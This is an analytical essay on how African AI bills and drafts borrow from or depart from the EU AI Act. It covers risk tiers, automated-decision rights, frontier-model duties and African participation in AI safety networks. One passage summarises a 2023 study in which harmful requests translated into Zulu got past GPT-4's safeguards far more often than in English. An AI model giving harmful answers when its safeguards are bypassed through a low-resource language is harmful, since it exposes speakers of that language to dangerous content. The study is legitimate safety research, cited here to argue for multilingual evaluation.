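TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* argues that the AI Act is partly a tool of European industrial policy. It also points out that a credit-scoring model tested in Britain may misjudge borrowers in Lagos or Accra, and calls for mandatory local testing. The credit-scoring example supports careful borrowing, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to reflect the place where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A Ghanaian version of that article could require lenders to use a model developed with suitable Ghanaian data.

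### The case for borrowing

Supporters of borrowing argue that writing a law from scratch takes a lot of work. Simons's essay in NorvanReports gives a version of this argument, that if Europe is willing to do the hard work of designing rules for a complex technology, other countries can save themselves the effort. Techpoint Africa says that copying the GDPR gave Nigerian policymakers a ready-made standard and was effective "to an extent", since it gave structure to a vague area of law and made people more aware of privacy.

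Simons nevertheless predicted that AI rules would spread less than the GDPR. By the time the EU wrote the GDPR, most countries broadly agreed on the value of protecting privacy and on what good rules looked like. AI could bring large benefits and its future is uncertain, so he expected governments to hesitate before adopting Europe's approach. The GDPR may therefore be a poor guide to how well borrowing will work for AI.

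Another argument for borrowing is interoperability, which lets companies use the same records and procedures under different countries' laws. If Kenya required the same technical documentation as the EU, a Kenyan company that sold credit scores in both markets could prepare it once. But a company with no European customers would pay for the documentation without getting this benefit. Governments can get part of the benefit without copying the Act, through the kind of guidance that Okoro and Radeljić recommend.

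Waiting also leaves people already affected by AI systems without the protection that new rules could give them. According to ITWeb, Olorunju, the legal scholar who wants AI rules based on South Africa's Constitution, thinks the country can no longer continue its "wait-and-see" approach. This is an argument for legislating soon, not for copying the EU, though a government with few drafters might protect people faster by borrowing.

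Governments can also change what they borrow. Musoni calls the AI Act a useful reference point for laws that fit African and international commitments, though she and her colleagues advised governments to test AI in regulatory sandboxes first rather than rush to legislate. But adaptation can make a law more demanding. Kenya's Bill, for example, includes job-loss assessments and prison terms.

### Evidence from Kenya

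Data-protection law offers the best evidence on whether borrowing works, because courts in several African countries have applied borrowed rules. One of the most important cases is Kenya's against Worldcoin, which scanned people's eyes with a device called the Orb and gave them cryptocurrency in return. The High Court held that consent obtained this way was invalid and that the company had illegally sent personal data abroad, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court at Nairobi ruled on investigation into Worldcoin over alleged violations*. The court ordered the company to stop collecting biometric data with the Orb and to delete what it had. The court relied largely on the Data Protection Act, much of which Kenya took from European law.

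The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. CIO Africa's *The Worldcoin Autopsy* reports that Kenya's data-protection regulator confirmed the deletion only in January 2026, after a three-year legal battle, and calls the affair a structural failure despite the result. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczynska, 2026) treats it as one of a growing number of cases in which local agencies have used existing law against a new technology, but also finds problems with enforcement, particularly over the deletion of data.

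Kenya's experience weakens Yilma and Mutung'u's suggestion that foreign origins explain poor enforcement. It does not refute their argument, since Kenya has a more active regulator than many African countries. The Malabo Convention was written in Africa and still took nine years to enter into force. Money, staff and political support probably matter more than where a rule came from. The EU had similar trouble and postponed the high-risk duties partly because of slow progress in setting up national authorities.

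*Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024) recommends that officials start with existing laws and regulators, then identify where AI requires new ones. Under this approach, a government could borrow different EU rules at different times. Courts and existing regulators could enforce a ban on social scoring or a duty to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. Conformity assessment also needs technical standards and people qualified to check systems against them. A country that copied it before having either would add to the unenforced laws that Yilma and Mutung'u describe.

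## What is copied, what is dropped, and whether frontier-risk rules travel

TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes Kenya's AI Bill as "borrowing heavily" from the AI Act and calls the new AI Commissioner its most consequential feature. But the drafters modelled the Commissioner's office on Kenya's own Data Protection Act. Like several other African texts, the Bill follows the EU in some provisions but not in others.

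None of the six texts compared below appears to be law in December 2026. The African Union's Strategy is an adopted policy, and South Africa has withdrawn its draft policy. Kenya's and Nigeria's texts are bills, and Ethiopia's and Angola's are drafts. The table uses five labels:

- **Copied wording:** distinctive phrases or terms match.
- **Borrowed structure:** the categories or their arrangement match, but the words differ.
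- **Common source:** a third text explains the resemblance to EU law.
- **Absent:** the text has no such rule, or none that resembles the EU's.
- **Unknown:** the text is not public, or nothing shows where the rule came from.

The source is an EU text unless the cell names another.

| Provision | African Union | Kenya | Ethiopia | Angola | Nigeria (2025 bill) | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
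| Definition of AI | Common source (UNESCO, OECD) | Common source (OECD) | Unknown | Unknown | Copied wording, through Brazil | Absent |
| Risk tiers | Absent | Borrowed structure | Borrowed structure | Borrowed structure (China) | Absent | Borrowed structure |
| Listed bans | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Borrowed structure, only in the data-protection amendment | Absent | Absent |
| High-risk duties | Absent | Borrowed structure | Unknown | Borrowed structure (China) | Absent | Unknown |
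| Conformity assessment | Absent | Copied wording, without the procedure | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Transparency | Common source (UNESCO) | Unknown | Unknown | Borrowed structure (China) | Borrowed structure (Britain) | Copied wording (Microsoft) |
| Automated-decision rights | Absent | Copied wording | Copied wording, in data-protection law | Borrowed structure (China) | Copied wording, in data-protection law | Copied wording, in data-protection law |
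| General-purpose models | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Borrowed structure (China) | Absent | Absent |
| Systemic risk | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Borrowed structure (China) | Absent | Absent |
| Fines | Absent | Borrowed structure (Kenyan law) | Unknown | Borrowed structure (Angolan law) | Copied wording (Nigerian law) | Absent |

Eleven of the table's 60 cells trace to the EU, four to its data-protection law and seven to the AI Act. None of the eleven is in the rows on general-purpose models, systemic risk or fines. Including Morocco's draft digital law and Egypt's guidelines would add mostly unknown cells, because no published account describes their rules in enough detail.

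### The pattern of borrowing

The right to challenge an automated decision has spread furthest. Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa adopted European wording on it, and it is already binding in all four. The right has been part of EU law since 1995 and fits into one section of a statute. Courts can use it to review a refused loan without technical standards or an AI regulator. Governments that adopted it could also hope for easier data transfers from the EU.

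African drafters have copied the AI Act's labels more than its procedures. A drafter can create four risk tiers in one clause, as Kenya did, but conformity assessment also needs standards and people qualified to apply them. Some of that capacity may develop without an AI law. *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* (Omelo) reports that the new centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and to reduce dependence on outside assessments. The EU's procedure would be more useful to a country with such a centre than it is to Kenya now.

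Penalties follow domestic law in every bill or draft whose fines are public. Fines have to fit with a country's other punishments, and legislators already have local formulas for setting them. No African text in the comparison uses the AI Act's percentages of worldwide turnover, which are among the Act's most distinctive features.

Angola's draft follows the Chinese scholars' proposal on individual rights as well as on large models. Oloyede and Adaramola list the draft's rights as equal treatment, information, privacy, challenges to automated decisions, protection for workers, protection for disadvantaged groups, and complaints. The Chinese proposal, in CSET's translation, covers the same seven subjects in the same order (Articles 32–40), with two other articles among them. Both texts also pair invisible identifiers in AI-generated content with visible labels where the public might be confused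 (Article 48 of the Chinese proposal). Angola's right to reject a fully automated decision therefore probably came from China, even though it looks European. China's 2021 data-protection law contains a similar right, which may itself be partly based on the GDPR.

African drafters also added rules on matters that the AI Act treats lightly or leaves to other laws. Several concern work and compensation, such as Kenya's job-loss assessments, Angola's compulsory insurance and South Africa's proposed fund for victims. Others concern the environment. Clause 30 of the Kenyan Bill, as reproduced by Oraro, requires the Commissioner's ethical guidelines to cover energy consumption and carbon footprints for AI systems in general, whereas the AI Act requires energy figures mainly from developers of general-purpose models. Angola's draft calls for public computing infrastructure to follow low-carbon principles.

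### Two systems under three sets of rules

Two hypothetical systems show the difference between the two kinds of EU rule. Suppose a lender offers small loans by phone, and its staff wrote a program that uses applicants' airtime and mobile-money records to predict whether they will repay. A second company, based abroad, sells access to a large language model with 400 billion parameters, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments).

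The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to adjust the model. For this model, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The table assumes that both companies offer their products in the place concerned.

| Question | EU | Kenya's Bill | Angola's draft |
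|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan scorer:** category | High-risk | Probably high-risk, because it is used in finance | Critical AI only if it is part of critical financial infrastructure or significantly affects personal rights |
| Checks before use | Conformity assessment by the lender; fundamental-rights impact assessment | Risk assessment; human rights impact assessment | Risk assessment; insurance |
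| Refused borrower | Notice that AI was used; human review under the GDPR | Human intervention; right to contest the decision | Explanation; new decision with a person involved |
| Position in December 2026 | AI Act duties postponed; GDPR applies | Bill not passed; Data Protection Act applies | Draft not passed |
| **Large model:** trigger for special duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Computing power, parameters or similar measures; figures unknown |
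| Contact with the authority | Developer notifies the Commission within two weeks | None | Registration within seven working days of designation |
| Testing | Adversarial testing; assessment and reduction of systemic risks | None | Security risk assessment at least once a year |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | None | Report to the regulator |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Required | None | None known |
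| Position in December 2026 | Duties apply | Bill not passed | Draft not passed |

#### The loan scorer

The lender wrote the program and uses it, so under the AI Act it is both provider and deployer. It will have to manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register the system in the EU database. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, so these duties don't apply until December 2027.

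Until then, a refused applicant in the EU must rely on the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the final refusal to a bank. Kenya copied much of Article 22, so Kenyan judges could find the ruling persuasive, though it does not bind them.

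Kenya's Bill would give the lender duties that it does not have under the AI Act. Besides the human rights assessment, the lender would have to disclose what it had done about bias, send the Commissioner an annual report and, if the program were likely to replace loan officers, assess the job losses. A qualified person would have to be able to override decisions that might affect human rights. But clause 26 requires the Commissioner to review assessments only for systems used in the public sector, so a private lender's assessment might not be reviewed until someone complained or an inspector asked for it.

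In December 2026, neither Kenya nor the EU has high-risk AI duties in effect for this program, and both protect the borrower through data-protection laws with closely related wording. A Kenyan borrower can also demand a written reply to a request for reconsideration.

Angola's draft forbids using AI to analyse behavioural habits, health or credit without consent, except to comply with the law. Article 34 of the Chinese proposal has a similar rule. Angola's rule would matter more to this lender than whether its program is "critical". A scorer that predicts repayment from someone's phone habits would need that consent, which a person who urgently needs money might give without much thought. The lender would also be liable for harm even if it had done nothing wrong.

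#### The large model

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes. A foreign developer that does this must therefore meet every EU duty in the table, as well as protect its model against theft and appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can already fine it for not complying.

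A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would stay below the threshold if it had up to about 110 billion parameters. So could a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. The EU would then no longer presume systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate the model. An Angolan threshold based on total parameters might cover both versions of the 400-billion-parameter model.

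The EU could unintentionally help Angola's regulator identify such models, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Angolan officials could use that list as a starting point for their own designations.

Kenya's Bill would impose no special duty for the model itself. A company that offered a chatbot based on it would have to disclose the chatbot's purpose and limitations, as it would for any AI system. The Bill's duties do not mention companies abroad, so it is unclear how far the foreign developer would have to comply.

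Leaving out the EU's rules for general-purpose models would also weaken Kenya's protections for individuals. If the lender replaced its program with one built on the foreign model, it would still have to explain its decisions and keep records of training datasets. In the EU, Article 53 requires the model's developer to give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. The Kenyan lender would have no right to that information and would have to meet its duties with whatever the developer chose to share.

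### Why the frontier rules stay behind

Few African companies could build a model this large. Training it on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take nearly three years. A frontier-risk provision passed in Kenya or Nigeria would therefore apply to almost no local companies.

But most EU countries have no such companies either, and Articles 51 to 55 apply mostly to foreign developers. African drafters are also willing to regulate foreigners, as Nigeria's bill and Angola's draft show. The lack of local developers makes frontier rules less urgent, but it doesn't fully explain their absence.

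Market size explains more, because few AI companies would give up a market of 450 million people to avoid EU rules. Angola has about 36 million people and Kenya fewer than 60 million, and they have much less to spend on average. A developer that disliked a Kenyan testing rule could keep its newest model out of Kenya. Kenyans would then lose the benefits, while criminals abroad could still use the model against them. This is a good reason to avoid expensive demands, but a weaker reason not to ask for a copy of the safety evaluations that the developer already produces for the EU, which would cost little to provide.

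The rules on general-purpose models also came late, since the 2021 proposal had none. That could explain the gap in Nigeria's bill, which drew indirectly on the proposal. It does not explain as well the gap in Kenya's Bill, which follows a later version of the Act, or in South Africa's draft, which appeared in April 2026. By then, drafters who wanted frontier rules could copy them from the AI Act or the Chinese proposal.

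Testing the most capable models is expensive. Checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, security clearances and a great deal of computing time. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI safety institute an initial £100 million, while many African data-protection regulators struggle to pay for ordinary investigations. The AI Act requires developers to do the testing. A regulator still needs staff who can judge the results, but far fewer than it would need to run the tests. Cost therefore explains why African governments have not set up large testing institutes, but it is a weaker explanation for why their bills do not require reports from developers.

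The Parliament of Kenya's digest of the country's Bill names everyday concerns, such as lost jobs and children's use of AI. A senator whose constituents complain about loan apps and deepfakes has an obvious reason to start with such concerns. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes a new African AI council that will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership, and the risks of AI to democracy and inclusion. None of the concerns in these two lists is a frontier risk in the sense of the EU's Code of Practice.

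Priorities and weak leverage seem to best explain why frontier-risk rules are omitted, though no drafter appears to have given a reason publicly. Angola, the exception, does not obviously have more leverage or more concern about frontier risk than Kenya, but its drafters followed a text that already contained a clause on large models. A country may therefore adopt a frontier-risk rule because the text it copied had one, without first deciding that the risk deserved a rule.

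### The case for frontier rules without frontier developers

A country can suffer harm from a model that nobody there built. Kenya's economy relies heavily on M-Pesa, a mobile-money service that people use to pay for shopping, rent and wages. If criminals used a foreign model to find a flaw in M-Pesa, Kenyans would suffer the damage, wherever the developer and the attackers were. A pathogen designed with a model's help would also spread beyond the country where the model was trained.

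Governments can prepare for some of these dangers without an AI law. Angola's parliament passed its cybersecurity law in August 2026 by 104 votes to 56. According to allAfrica's *Angola Adopts Cybersecurity Law*, the law protects critical infrastructure and essential services by preventing and detecting incidents, responding to them and recovering afterwards. Hospitals and power companies need such plans whether or not an attacker uses AI. But a cybersecurity law of this kind does not normally make a developer warn anyone that its next model is much better at finding security flaws, and such a warning is too late to be useful once a network has detected an attack.

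The stronger case for frontier rules in countries without developers is therefore that they could require developers to tell local regulators about serious incidents. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer must report these incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. It has no duty under the Act to tell a regulator in Nairobi or Luanda. Angola's draft would create such a duty, but Kenya's Bill would not, even for high-risk systems.

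A parliament could fill this gap with a short clause requiring any company that offers a model above the EU's threshold to send the local regulator the same incident reports it sends to Brussels, at the same time. The regulator would not need a laboratory or its own definition of systemic risk, and the developer would have little extra work.

Even with such a clause, companies might refuse to share sensitive security details with a regulator whose own systems could leak. The clause would also do little about models that anyone can download, because a user who had removed the safeguards would not report the consequences. And a small regulator might have nobody who could act on a technical warning.

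Another reason for African governments to seek access to evaluations is that a safeguard that works in English may fail in an African language. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tested this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by translating harmful requests from English. The model gave harmful answers to about 53% of the requests in Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have since improved their safeguards, so the figures do not describe current systems, but they show why a good result in English is not enough for a regulator in South Africa, where millions of people speak Zulu. Evaluating a frontier model can therefore require knowledge that African researchers have and many developers lack.

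### African participation in frontier safety

Kenya already contributes some of that knowledge. It was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on shared methods for testing advanced models. One of its joint exercises tested safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili.

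Membership gives Kenyan officials contact with people who test frontier models, but no legal power over developers. Kenya had no testing institute comparable to Britain's when it joined, so it depends more on its partners than they do on it.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and each nominated a member of the expert panel that advised on the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. Kimaiyo linked a later edition to Kenya's move towards a national AI policy and noted that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. African officials can therefore draw evidence and vocabulary from it, but not legal provisions.

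Two recent Kenyan initiatives are harder to classify. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is working on a declaration on AI safety with Australia, Britain and other countries. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said the subject had gained momentum after a session between Presidents William Ruto and Emmanuel Macron at a summit in Nairobi. The initiative focuses on protecting children, so it concerns the products they use more than biological weapons or a loss of human control. The words "AI safety" in an African document are therefore weak evidence that it contains a frontier-risk provision.

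The second initiative is an agreement between Kenya and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that sets up a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). They signed it in September, days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report. A government can get information and expertise faster this way than through legislation, and a small country may find it easier to negotiate with a developer than to threaten it with fines. But an agreement with one company does not cover its competitors, and a regulator that relies on a developer's goodwill may find it harder to criticise that developer.

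Research groups give African governments a more independent source of advice. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town train people to work on risks from advanced AI. They are small compared with the British institute or a developer's safety team. Still, a parliament that wanted a clause on frontier incidents could now ask researchers in its own region to help write it.

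Frontier-risk ideas have already entered African documents from sources other than EU law. The African Union drew on a British government paper, Nigeria's strategy on the Bletchley Declaration, and Angola's draft on a Chinese proposal. South Africa's withdrawn draft probably drew on British and Microsoft ideas. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act are not the most likely source in any of these four cases.

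These settings are not fully separate from the EU, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, belongs to the testing network and nominated a member of the report's expert panel. EU officials can influence their African counterparts in these settings, and companies that test their models for the EU may later offer the same evaluations elsewhere. African governments mostly get ideas and test methods this way, which they would still have to turn into law.

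So far only Angola's draft attempts this, and its main source was not the international safety network. Kenya participates in that network more than any other African country, yet its Bill leaves out general-purpose models. This may be because an individual senator sponsored the Bill, while the president's envoy and the ministries handle the diplomacy. Kenya's planned AI policy will come from the executive, so it is a better place to look for the network's influence. Rules for general-purpose models could also be added after the Bill passes, because clause 37 would require a review every three years that covers emerging risks and international best practices.
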